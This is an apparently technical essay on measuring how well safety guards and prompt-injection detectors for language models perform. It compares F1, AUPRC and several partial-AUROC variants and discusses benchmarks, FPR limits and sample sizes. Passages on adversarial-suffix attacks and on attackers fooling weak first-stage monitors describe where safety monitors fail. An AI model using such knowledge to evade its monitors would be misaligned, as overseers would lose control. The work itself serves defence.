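F1 evaluates a guard's decisions at one threshold and depends on the test set's base rate. Partial AUROC averages the detection rate over a range of strict thresholds and doesn't depend on the base rate. AUPRC covers all thresholds but does depend on the base rate. The three measures can therefore rank the same guards differently.

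### The best F1 of guards A and B

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for F1 at any base rate π. In terms of TPR and FPR, it simplifies to

F1 = 2 · TPR / (TPR + 1 + FPR · (1 − π) / π)

The last term in the denominator is the number of false alarms per attack in the data. On a balanced test set it equals the FPR, so it can't exceed 1. With 999 benign examples per attack, it is 999 times the FPR.

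Guard A, whose curve runs straight from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1), reaches its highest F1 on a balanced test set at an FPR of 0, where F1 is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Guard B reaches its highest F1 at the corner of its curve, at an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.90, where F1 is 1.8 / 2 = 0.90. Anyone choosing by balanced F1 would pick guard B.

In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, guard B would catch 900 attacks at that threshold and raise 99,900 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.9% and its F1 about 0.018. No other threshold would give it a higher F1 on this traffic. Guard A would catch 600 attacks without any false alarms, so its F1 would still be 0.75.

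| Share of attacks | Best F1, guard A | Best F1, guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.018 |

Guard A has the higher F1 once fewer than one example in six is an attack. F1 therefore doesn't inherently favour guards with many false alarms, though it often does on a balanced test set. The max-normalised partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% is 0.61 for guard A and 0.225 for guard B in every row.

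### Thresholds chosen to maximise F1

Researchers often set a guard's threshold where F1 is highest. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that this threshold is half the maximum F1 if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the examples with a score of 0.3 are attacks.

F1 equals 2TP / (attacks + flags). Flagging one more example with probability p of being an attack adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so flagging more examples keeps raising F1 until p falls to half of F1.

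For a calibrated guard, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, so it is never above 0.5. A guard with a best F1 of 0.60 would flag every prompt with at least a 30% chance of being an attack, including many that are probably harmless. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would set the threshold much higher.

Lipton and colleagues also show that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by flagging everything, which gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the fraction of positive examples. On a balanced test set this is 0.67, so an F1 of 0.67 on such a set is no evidence that a guard works.

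### Guard comparisons that use F1

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports average F1 as its main result. It compares specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models with a classifier prompt. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

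Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from three datasets:

- WildGuardTest: 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some synthetic
- ToxicChat: 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic
- XSTest: 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts

The average gives the three F1 scores equal weight so that the large ToxicChat set doesn't dominate. But false positives still affect the scores very unequally, because the base rates differ. A guard that catches 80% of the unsafe prompts in both ToxicChat and XSTest would have the following F1 scores.

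| FPR | F1 on XSTest | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The same reduction in false alarms adds 0.05 to one score and 0.26 to the other. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from, and it publishes recall and the share of safe prompts allowed alongside the average. But it converts every output to "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator can't use its results to find which guard has the highest recall at an FPR of 1%.

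*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 14 guards and 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. It ranks the guards by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. It doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its recall, precision and numbers of safe and unsafe texts.

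| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | FPR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.840 | 0.688 | 0.756 | 46% |
| Flagging everything | 1 | 0.547 | 0.707 | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.455 | 0.822 | 0.586 | 12% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 54% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.249 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 7% |

Eight of the 14 guards have a lower F1 than a rule that flags everything. ShieldGemma and PoliteGuard have almost the same F1, but PoliteGuard, which Intel built to detect impolite text, flags safe texts nearly as often as unsafe ones. ShieldGemma flags unsafe texts almost four times as often as safe ones.

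These false positive rates are probably much higher than the guards would have on ordinary traffic, because most of the safe texts are borderline. All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with automatic toxicity scores, and Harsh and colleagues count a text as safe if its score is 0.5 or lower. About 79% of the safe texts score between 0.3 and 0.5.

The study also reports ROC-AUC, but the values match (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, the area under a ROC curve with a single operating point, so they don't measure how the guards would perform at other thresholds.

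Qwen3Guard's result depends heavily on whether its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe. If it does, recall rises from 0.468 to 0.840 and F1 from 0.613 to 0.756, an improvement that Harsh and colleagues cite as a reason to count it that way. But the calculated FPR also rises, from about 7% to 46%, so on this test set the setting with the higher F1 flags almost half of the safe texts.

Harsh and colleagues also varied the toxicity score above which a text counts as unsafe. With a cutoff of 0.3, 91% of the texts are unsafe, and with a cutoff of 0.7, only 24% are. The guards' verdicts don't change, but raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Qwen3Guard's recall from 0.712 to 0.923 and lowers its precision from 0.965 to 0.338. Its F1 drops from 0.819 to 0.494, which takes it from first place to tenth. The researchers call the rankings stable, and Qwen3Guard does stay first by recall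 throughout, but the F1 ranking is not stable.

Partial AUROC can't be calculated from these results because both benchmarks use only labels. Akinrele and Gowda had graded scores for their prompt-injection detectors, so they could compare F1 with detection at low false positive rates. They used a validation set to choose the threshold that maximised each detector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 for attacks and its F1 for benign prompts. They then kept that threshold when testing on new data.

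On a test set of 384 harmful prompts and 384 ordinary instructions, four of their detectors performed as follows, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.753 | 0.337 |
| RoBERTa combined with a rule-based score | 0.750 | 0.456 |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.717 | 0.187 |
| The same, with a fallback model for uncertain prompts | 0.716 | 0 |

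The last two detectors have nearly the same macro-F1, but at an FPR of 1% one catches 19% of attacks and the other catches none. The first two also differ far more in TPR than in macro-F1. The exact values are uncertain because an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms here, but macro-F1 would not show that the fallback design fails at strict thresholds.

### A test set with 88.2% attacks

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples, of which 41,981 (88.2%) were attacks. They compared Jev, a commercial model built to return calibrated probabilities, with two sizes of Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard 2 and with GPT-5.5 as a judge that writes out a probability. The last two columns show results at the default threshold of 0.5.

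| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 0.977 | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.973 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 0.920 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.908 | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% |

Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.88 on this test set, so a value above 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random classifier's AUPRC equals the base rate. The smaller Prompt Guard is barely above this random baseline, and at an FPR of 1% it catches slightly fewer attacks than random scores would. Lan and colleagues attribute the high AUPRC values partly to the share of attacks in the test set, and they conclude that none of the detectors could block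 prompts on its own at a low FPR.

F1 is just as misleading here. At the default threshold, the judge has an F1 of about 0.90, while flagging every request would score 0.94. The judge's precision is 98% on the test set, but with the same TPR and FPR it would be 0.6% if 1 in 1,000 requests were an attack.

The max-normalised partial AUROC up to an FPR of 1% can't exceed the TPR at that limit, so it is at most 0.125 for Jev and lower for the other three. These low values would make the weakness obvious whatever the share of attacks in the data. The judge has the highest AUROC and AUPRC, but Jev catches more attacks at an FPR of 1%. This change in ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Lan and colleagues don't report confidence intervals and their data come from several very different sources.

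### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for this in bioinformatics. They simulated two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8. One ranks many positives above nearly all negatives, which they call good early retrieval, and the other doesn't. They tested both with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and with ten negatives per positive. The simulated score distributions imply the following values.

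| Measure | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC, balanced | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| AUPRC, ten negatives per positive | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Max-normalised partial AUROC, α = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

AUPRC distinguishes the two classifiers and AUROC doesn't. Partial AUROC also distinguishes them, and it does so without any change in the data.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar disagreement in real data when they re-tested five programs that search for microRNA genes. On a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772.

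More recent papers make the same argument. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that a low FPR can hide a large number of false positives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also rejects AUROC, because its task requires controlling the share of detections that are false.

The warning is correct, but it mainly concerns how people interpret an FPR. If two guards have the same TPR, the one with the lower FPR also has higher precision at every base rate. Partial AUROC has the same problem, because its limit is also an FPR.

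McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that AUPRC is generally better for rare positives. They show that both measures average the FPR at the scores of the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (FPR / share of all examples flagged)

AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking because it divides by the share of examples flagged. The choice between the measures therefore depends on which mistakes matter most for the way people will use the classifier, and a low base rate alone isn't enough to decide it.

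In the nine-example list from the start, an attack comes directly below a benign example in two places. The table gives the gain from swapping each pair, with partial AUROC computed over a range that covers only the top benign example.

| Pair swapped | AUROC | AUPRC | Average TPR up to 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign 0.80, attack 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.063 | +0.25 |
| Benign 0.40, attack 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.024 | 0 |

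AUROC rises by the same amount for both swaps. AUPRC rises more for the swap near the top, and partial AUROC rises only for that swap. So AUPRC gives mistakes gradually less weight further down the ranking, while partial AUROC gives them full weight up to a false positive rate limit and none beyond it.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. When misses are very serious, as in cancer screening, they recommend AUROC because the threshold will probably be low. Safety classifiers fit neither case well because misses and false positives can both be very serious. A limit on the FPR describes this situation better, and partial AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR both use one.

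McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, improving AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly choosing the random change that most improved overall AUPRC made the ranking within the second group worse. On real datasets, the effect was milder and mixed. A guard might similarly improve for languages in which attacks are common but not for others. They didn't test partial AUROC, but it probably carries a similar risk, since improvements at false positive rates above its limit don't raise it.

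They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the preference for precision-recall curves rests on a misinterpretation.

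AUPRC can still be a useful measure for guards. On a balanced test set, guard B has a slightly higher AUPRC than guard A, 0.88 against 0.86. With one attack per 1,000 requests, guard A has an AUPRC of 0.60 and guard B has 0.008. At a realistic base rate, AUPRC therefore identifies the better guard for strict false positive limits without requiring a choice of α. However, few test sets have a realistic base rate. Researchers can recalculate precision for an assumed base rate from the ROC curve, but they then have to defend that assumption.

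### When F1 is the better choice

An operator who buys a guard with a fixed threshold needs to know how well it works at that threshold. Partial AUROC can overstate this because it includes performance at thresholds the guard doesn't use. For example, the defence in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* ranked poisoned documents fairly well but missed nearly all of them at its deployed threshold, so its F1 there would be close to zero.

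Lan and colleagues give another example of what ranking measures don't measure. They adjusted Prompt Guard's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. For the larger version, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual attack rates from 0.82 to 0.57. The scaling didn't change the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change partial AUROC.

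F1 is also a reasonable choice for guards that return only a verdict, for which partial AUROC means little. It is useful too when the test data have the same base rate as the traffic. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, so F1 on it may be a fair guide to how a guard would perform on a similar public chatbot. *VAE-Inf* uses a known base rate to set the threshold. In its credit card data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so it flags the 0.17% with the highest scores. The number of flags then equals the number of frauds, which makes precision, recall and F1 identical.

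Even for a fixed threshold, a paper should report TPR and FPR alongside F1, because readers can't tell from F1 alone how many harmless requests a guard would block. With TPR and FPR, they can also calculate F1 for their own base rate.

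## How the choice of range changes the result

A partial AUROC depends on the limit α as well as on the guard. Two guards can have the same score at one limit but perform very differently at the threshold an operator uses. At another limit, either guard may score higher.

### Two guards with the same score

Guard C catches no attacks at false positive rates below 2.5% and every attack above that. Guard D catches half of the attacks at every false positive rate up to 10%. With α = 0.05, guard C has a TPR of 0 over half of the range and 1 over the other half, so its average TPR is 0.50. Guard D's average is also 0.50, so their raw areas and McClish scores are equal too.

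At a 1% FPR, guard C would catch no attacks and guard D would catch half. At 3%, guard C would catch them all. For any α above 0.025, guard C's average TPR is 1 − 0.025/α, while guard D's stays at 0.50.

| FPR limit | TPR at the limit, guard C | TPR at the limit, guard D | Average TPR, guard C | Average TPR, guard D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
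| 5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Guard D has the higher partial AUROC at every α below 5%, and guard C has the higher one at every α above it. The ROC curves cross at 2.5%, so the ranking by partial AUROC changes at a much higher false positive rate than the ranking by TPR. This is because partial AUROC averages the TPR over all false positive rates up to α, and guard C needs perfect detection over a wide range of rates to offset its low TPR at the lowest ones.

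The delay is longer for guards A and B. Their curves cross at an FPR of about 7%, but guard A has the higher partial AUROC until α reaches about 17%. At α = 0.10, guard A scores 0.62 and guard B scores 0.45, although guard B catches more attacks at a 10% FPR.

### A sudden jump in published results

Real detectors can have curves like guard C's. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on known benign and malicious prompts. One family of attacks, SAA, adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The benign test set had 500 prompts, so the whole increase came as false alarms rose from 27 to 38.

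These two operating points bound the partial AUROC because the TPR never falls as the FPR rises. With α = 0.05, every FPR in the range is below 5.4%, so the TPR, and therefore its average, is at most 0.114.

With α = 0.10, the highest possible average assumes that the TPR is 0.114 all the way up to 5.4% and jumps to 1 immediately afterwards:

(0.054 · 0.114 + 0.046 · 1) / 0.10 = 0.52

The lowest possible average assumes a TPR of 0 up to 5.4%, 0.114 from there to 7.6%, and 1 after that:

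(0.022 · 0.114 + 0.024 · 1) / 0.10 = 0.27

Doubling α therefore more than doubles the score, from at most 0.114 to between 0.27 and 0.52. A wider range can't lower a guard's max-normalised score, but an increase this large comes from one steep section of the curve. MTK also caught none of these attacks at an FPR of 1.4%, which lowers the two upper bounds to 0.08 and 0.51.

The choice of range can also change which detector ranks first. On Llama 3, MTK caught 17% of attacks at a nominal 1% FPR, averaged over 12 attack families, while a linear probe caught 42%. At a nominal 5% FPR, MTK caught 74% and the probe 68%. The detectors' actual FPRs were nearly equal in both comparisons. The same reversal occurred on Mistral, but there MTK had an unfair advantage at the nominal 5% setting because its actual FPR was 4.8% and the probe's was 2.8%.

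*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, reports ROC curves that cross at an even lower FPR. Adding a suffix to each prompt raised a probe's AUROC on a Llama model from 0.898 to 0.934 when the suffix had no content related to harm, and to 0.936 when it named malicious intent. At a 1% FPR, however, the probe did worse with the suffix unrelated to harm than with no suffix, while naming malicious intent helped a lot.

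### How the average weights different rates

In an average up to α = 0.05, false positive rates from 1% to 5% have four times the weight of those from 0 to 1%, because the interval is four times as wide. A guard that catches nothing below a 1% false positive rate and everything above it therefore scores 0.80. False positive rates below 0.1% have only 2% of the weight.

An operator who plans to run a guard at a 0.1% false positive rate learns little from a partial AUROC up to 5%, because most of that range lies above 0.1%. Reducing α to 0.001 would fix this, but few test sets have enough benign examples to measure such a small range. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to focus on low rates.

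### TPR at a fixed false positive rate

The simplest alternative is to report the TPR at one false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend this, preferably at 1%, and keep 5% for comparison with earlier work.

The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate needs no normalisation, and readers can calculate precision from it for any base rate. It separates guards C and D at a 1% false positive rate because performance at other thresholds doesn't affect it.

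A result at a single false positive rate doesn't show what happens at nearby rates. MTK looks almost useless against SAA at a false positive rate of 5.4% and perfect at 7.6%, and a reader who saw only one of these results would not suspect the other. This matters because operators rarely get exactly the false positive rate they set the threshold to produce.

The TPR at a single FPR can also be very noisy. With 500 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms, so the threshold falls between the fifth and sixth highest benign scores. If the test set included a few more benign prompts that resemble attacks, the threshold would be higher and the TPR might be much lower. Partial AUROC up to 1% depends on the same few benign prompts, so it is usually only somewhat less noisy.

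Reporting the TPR at several false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, solves part of the problem. Guard C would have TPRs of 0, 0 and 1, and guard D would have 0.50 at all three rates. These numbers don't give a single ranking, but in this case one would hide the main difference between the guards.

### Log-scaled AUROC

Another option is to average over a range but give the lower rates more weight. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to compare low-compute detectors for requests about biological weapons. They measured the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis. They considered full AUROC unreliable at low rates and the TPR at a single rate too noisy.

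He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, adopted the same measure and the same range, which they define in words in an appendix. As a formula, with a as the lower limit and b as the upper one, it is

L = (1 / ln(b/a)) · ∫ TPR(u) / u du, from u = a to u = b

On a logarithmic axis, a small step du in the false positive rate u has a width of du/u, so steps of equal size count for more at lower rates. Dividing by ln(b/a), the total width of the axis, gives a perfect guard a score of 1. This division isn't in the appendix, but the published scores reach 100%, which is consistent with it. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, random scores get about 0.02.

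| False positive rates | Weight in the ordinary average up to 10% | Weight in log-scaled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% to 5% | 40% | 35% |
| 5% to 10% | 50% | 15% |

Guard C catches everything at false positive rates between 2.5% and 10%. That range is 30% of the logarithmic axis, so Guard C scores 0.30, while Guard D scores 0.50. The ordinary partial AUROC up to 10% reverses the order, with 0.75 for Guard C and 0.50 for Guard D.

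He and colleagues found a similar difference in real results. They developed a probe that flags a conversation only if several passages look harmful, to avoid false alarms caused by a single technical term. On general high-stakes conversations with Llama 3.1, it had the highest AUROC of the probes they tested, 0.957. But when their log-scaled scores are averaged over the six test sets, it ranks fourth out of six, at 0.665, behind a probe with learned attention weights at 0.697.

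On conversations about biology, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.982, only slightly above the 0.974 of an earlier streaming probe. The reported gains were larger on the other two measures, at 35.55% in TPR at a 1% FPR and 16.80% in log-scaled AUROC. He and colleagues noticed that these two measures moved closely together and made log-scaled AUROC their default.

The main drawback of a logarithmic axis is that it never reaches zero, so researchers have to choose a lower cut-off, and the score depends on that choice. Lowering the cut-off from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce guard C's score from 0.30 to 0.20 and leave guard D's at 0.50. As the cut-off approaches zero, the score approaches the share of attacks that a guard catches with no false alarms.

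The usual range also starts too high for some deployed guards. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham and colleagues refuses 0.05% of production traffic, but the lowest false positive rate the measure covers is 0.1%.

When the test set is small, a log-scaled average can depend heavily on a single benign example. One of the benign sets that He and colleagues used has only 50 examples, so its lowest false positive rate above zero is 2%. The interval from 0.1% to 2% takes up 65% of the logarithmic axis, and throughout it the TPR is the share of attacks that outscore the highest-scoring benign example. In an ordinary average up to 10%, that example would determine 20% of the score. With so little data, a log-scaled score is only somewhat steadier than the TPR at 1%, which depends entirely on that example.

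### Two-way partial AUROC

A guard that misses most attacks may be of little use even if it raises no false alarms. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, made this argument for medical tests. Too many false positives use up scarce treatment, while missing patients with a lethal disease is unethical. They proposed a measure with a maximum false positive rate α and a minimum TPR q. It counts only the area under the ROC curve that lies to the left of α and above q:

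U = ∫ max(TPR(u) − q, 0) du, from u = 0 to u = α

Dividing by the largest possible value, α · (1 − q), gives a score from 0 to 1. The measure also has a pairwise form, which uses the highest-scoring share α of benign examples, as partial AUROC does, but only the lowest-scoring share 1 − q of attacks.

In the earlier example with 25 scores, α = 0.10 keeps the benign examples at 0.85 and 0.60. Setting q = 0.40 removes the two highest-scoring attacks and leaves those at 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. The attack scores higher than the benign example in only one of the six pairs (0.80 against 0.60), so the result is 1/6, or 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary max-normalised measure.

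Concentrating on the attacks that are hardest for a guard to catch makes sense for safety, because attackers can keep trying until something works. But every guard that stays below the minimum TPR scores zero, so if the minimum is 60%, a guard that catches 59% of attacks scores the same as one that catches none. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors based on internal activity, and none caught more than 42% of attacks on average at a nominal 1% FPR. A minimum of 50% with α = 0.01 would probably give most of them zero.

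With a minimum TPR of 0.60, this measure separates guards C and D in the opposite direction from the other alternatives.

| Measure | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partial AUROC, α = 0.05, max-normalised | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-scaled AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Two-way partial AUROC, α = 0.05, TPR at least 0.60, normalised | 0.50 | 0 |

If guard D caught 55% of attacks, it would have the higher ordinary partial AUROC, but its two-way score would still be 0. Yang and colleagues also present a case in which their measure reverses the usual ranking. That case is less convincing because their version of the usual measure starts at the false positive rate where each curve reaches the minimum true positive rate, so it covers a different range for each classifier.

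Thorat and Caines made two-way partial AUROC the main measure in their study of detectors for AI-written text because it is the strictest of their four measures and shows differences that the others may not show. They use the other three, ordinary partial AUROC, full AUROC and average precision, only to break ties. They write the minimum TPR as α and the maximum FPR as β, so their α is not the one used here.

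They also trained classifiers to maximise partial AUROC. On their own test set, these did slightly worse than conventionally trained classifiers. On student essays from other sources, the best classifier trained this way caught 84% of AI-written essays at an FPR of 0.7%. The best conventional classifier caught 86% but wrongly flagged 91% of the human-written essays, which is worse than guessing. This result is a good reason to test the training objective on safety classifiers, though one comparison doesn't show that it would help them.

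### Choosing α from the guard's role

The right range depends on what happens after a guard flags something. If the guard blocks requests without any further check, each false alarm is a refusal that a user sees, and α has to be very small. The base rate gives a rough ceiling. Suppose that missing an attack costs k times as much as a false alarm. Even a guard that catches everything does more harm than good once its false positive rate exceeds

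k · π / (1 − π)

With one attack per 1,000 requests and k = 10, the ceiling on the false positive rate is about 1%. For requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, k may be so large that the ceiling is meaningless. The limit then depends on how many wrongful refusals users will tolerate.

If people review the flags, their capacity limits the usable false positive rate. A team that can check 500 flags a day on a service with a million daily requests can handle a rate of at most 0.05%. For a guard that checks every step of an agent's work, the operator has to start from the acceptable false positive rate per task and work out the rate per step from that.

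A cheap first stage can have a much larger α because its flags only send requests to a stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of such a system as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on, in other words its false positive rate. In their illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, and the most expensive second stage costs 100%. A total budget of 5% therefore allows f = 4.9%. With a second stage that costs 25%, the same budget allows almost 20%. In their tests, a good first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

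The first stage still needs a high TPR, because attacks it misses never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 80% of attacks, the whole system can catch at most 80%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers may find it easier to fool the weaker model, and they hadn't tested their detectors against people trying to do so.

For a first stage, a range around the planned false positive rate is a better choice than one that starts at zero. From 0% to 10% false positives, guard A has the higher partial AUROC, although guard B catches far more attacks at 10%. Between 5% and 10%, guard B has an average TPR of 0.68 and guard A has 0.63. Comparing the guards' TPRs at the planned rate and on either side of it would also favor guard B.

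The second stage needs its own range. In Anthropic's final design, about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage and the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage refuses about 0.9% of what it receives. An α of about 1% would suit it, but only on a test set of benign requests that the first stage has already flagged. On ordinary requests, the equivalent limit for the whole system is 0.05%.

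### Why researchers should fix α in advance

When ROC curves cross, a researcher who has seen them can determine which classifier scores higher by choosing α. The developer of guard C could report results at 10% and the developer of guard D at 1%, and both would have correct figures and a limit that sounds reasonable.

The risk exists even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose two guards are equally good, and a developer compares them at false positive rate limits of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. If each comparison were decided independently by chance, the developer's own guard would win at least one of them 94% of the time. The real figure is lower because the ranges overlap, but still well above 50%. Ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests don't account for this kind of selection.

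Researchers need to be just as careful when choosing settings for the alternatives to partial AUROC: the rate for TPR at a fixed FPR, the two limits for log-scaled AUROC, and the minimum TPR as well as α for two-way partial AUROC. One simple safeguard is to reuse a published range, as He and colleagues did, provided it suits the guard's role. Researchers can also write down the range and their reason for choosing it before they score the test set.

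If the benign set is too small for the planned α, collecting more benign examples solves the problem. Switching to a larger α would measure performance over a range of false positive rates that the operator didn't ask about. Publishing the full ROC curve or the individual scores lets readers calculate the partial AUROC for other values of α, and reporting it at half and twice the chosen α would reveal a jump like MTK's.

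## How the test data change the result

At α = 0.01, only the two highest-scoring of 200 benign prompts count toward a guard's partial AUROC, and each accounts for half of the result.

### How many benign examples are enough

The Gaussian model gives an idea of how noisy such a result is. If a guard with a true AUROC of 0.95 is tested on many random sets of 200 benign prompts, the share of attacks that score above every benign prompt ranges from 0.13 to 0.56 in the middle 90% of sets. This variation comes from the choice of benign prompts, so adding more attacks to the test wouldn't narrow the range.

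*LaRA* (2026), which tests methods for detecting leaked test questions in a model's training data, used 30 leaked and 30 clean examples in each evaluation set. With 30 clean examples, an FPR of 5% allows at most one false alarm. After resampling the data 10,000 times, the researchers concluded that small differences in TPR at a 5% FPR were not meaningful at this sample size.

An operator who sets a threshold from benign examples can calculate the least number needed. Suppose the operator takes n independent benign examples, sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, and flags only what scores above it. Let c be the score that exactly a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. The guard's true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below c, which means that all n examples scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of this failure is

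(1 − α)^n

For 95% confidence, this chance can be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| FPR limit | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this requirement applies only to the examples held back for setting the threshold, not to the training data.

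With the minimum number, the operator has to accept a very strict threshold that flags none of the examples. A larger set permits a looser one. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general rule. If r of the n benign examples score above the threshold, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most

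Σ C(n, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n − i), for i = 0 to r

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. To certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the operator can allow no false alarms among 299 examples, four among 1,000 and 83 among 10,000.

A threshold that flags 1% of the negatives in a sample can have a true FPR above 1%. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of which were negative. In each dataset, they chose the loosest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the negatives. About half of these thresholds had a true FPR above 5%.

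A test set just large enough to certify a threshold is still too small to estimate partial AUROC precisely. With 299 benign examples and α = 0.01, the estimate depends on about three of them.

### Confidence intervals

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a partial AUROC with a bootstrap, in four steps:

1. Draw as many attacks as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
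2. Do the same for the benign examples.
3. Find the highest-scoring share α of the new benign set and calculate the partial AUROC.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling the positives and negatives separately keeps the size of each group fixed. *pROC* does this by default. It uses the bootstrap for partial areas because DeLong's method, a faster formula for the full area, can't handle them. In its worked example, the task is to predict which of 141 patients will recover poorly from a brain haemorrhage. The best predictor had a raw area of 0.031 for false positive rates up to 10%, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.050. Dividing by 0.10 gives an average TPR of 0.31, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.50.

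The bootstrap can only reuse examples from the test set. If the set contains no very hard benign prompts, neither will any of the resamples, and the interval will be too optimistic. In the extreme case, a guard that ranks all 50 attacks above all 50 benign prompts scores 1 in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, omits bootstrap intervals for AUROC because they are unreliable for scores so close to the maximum.

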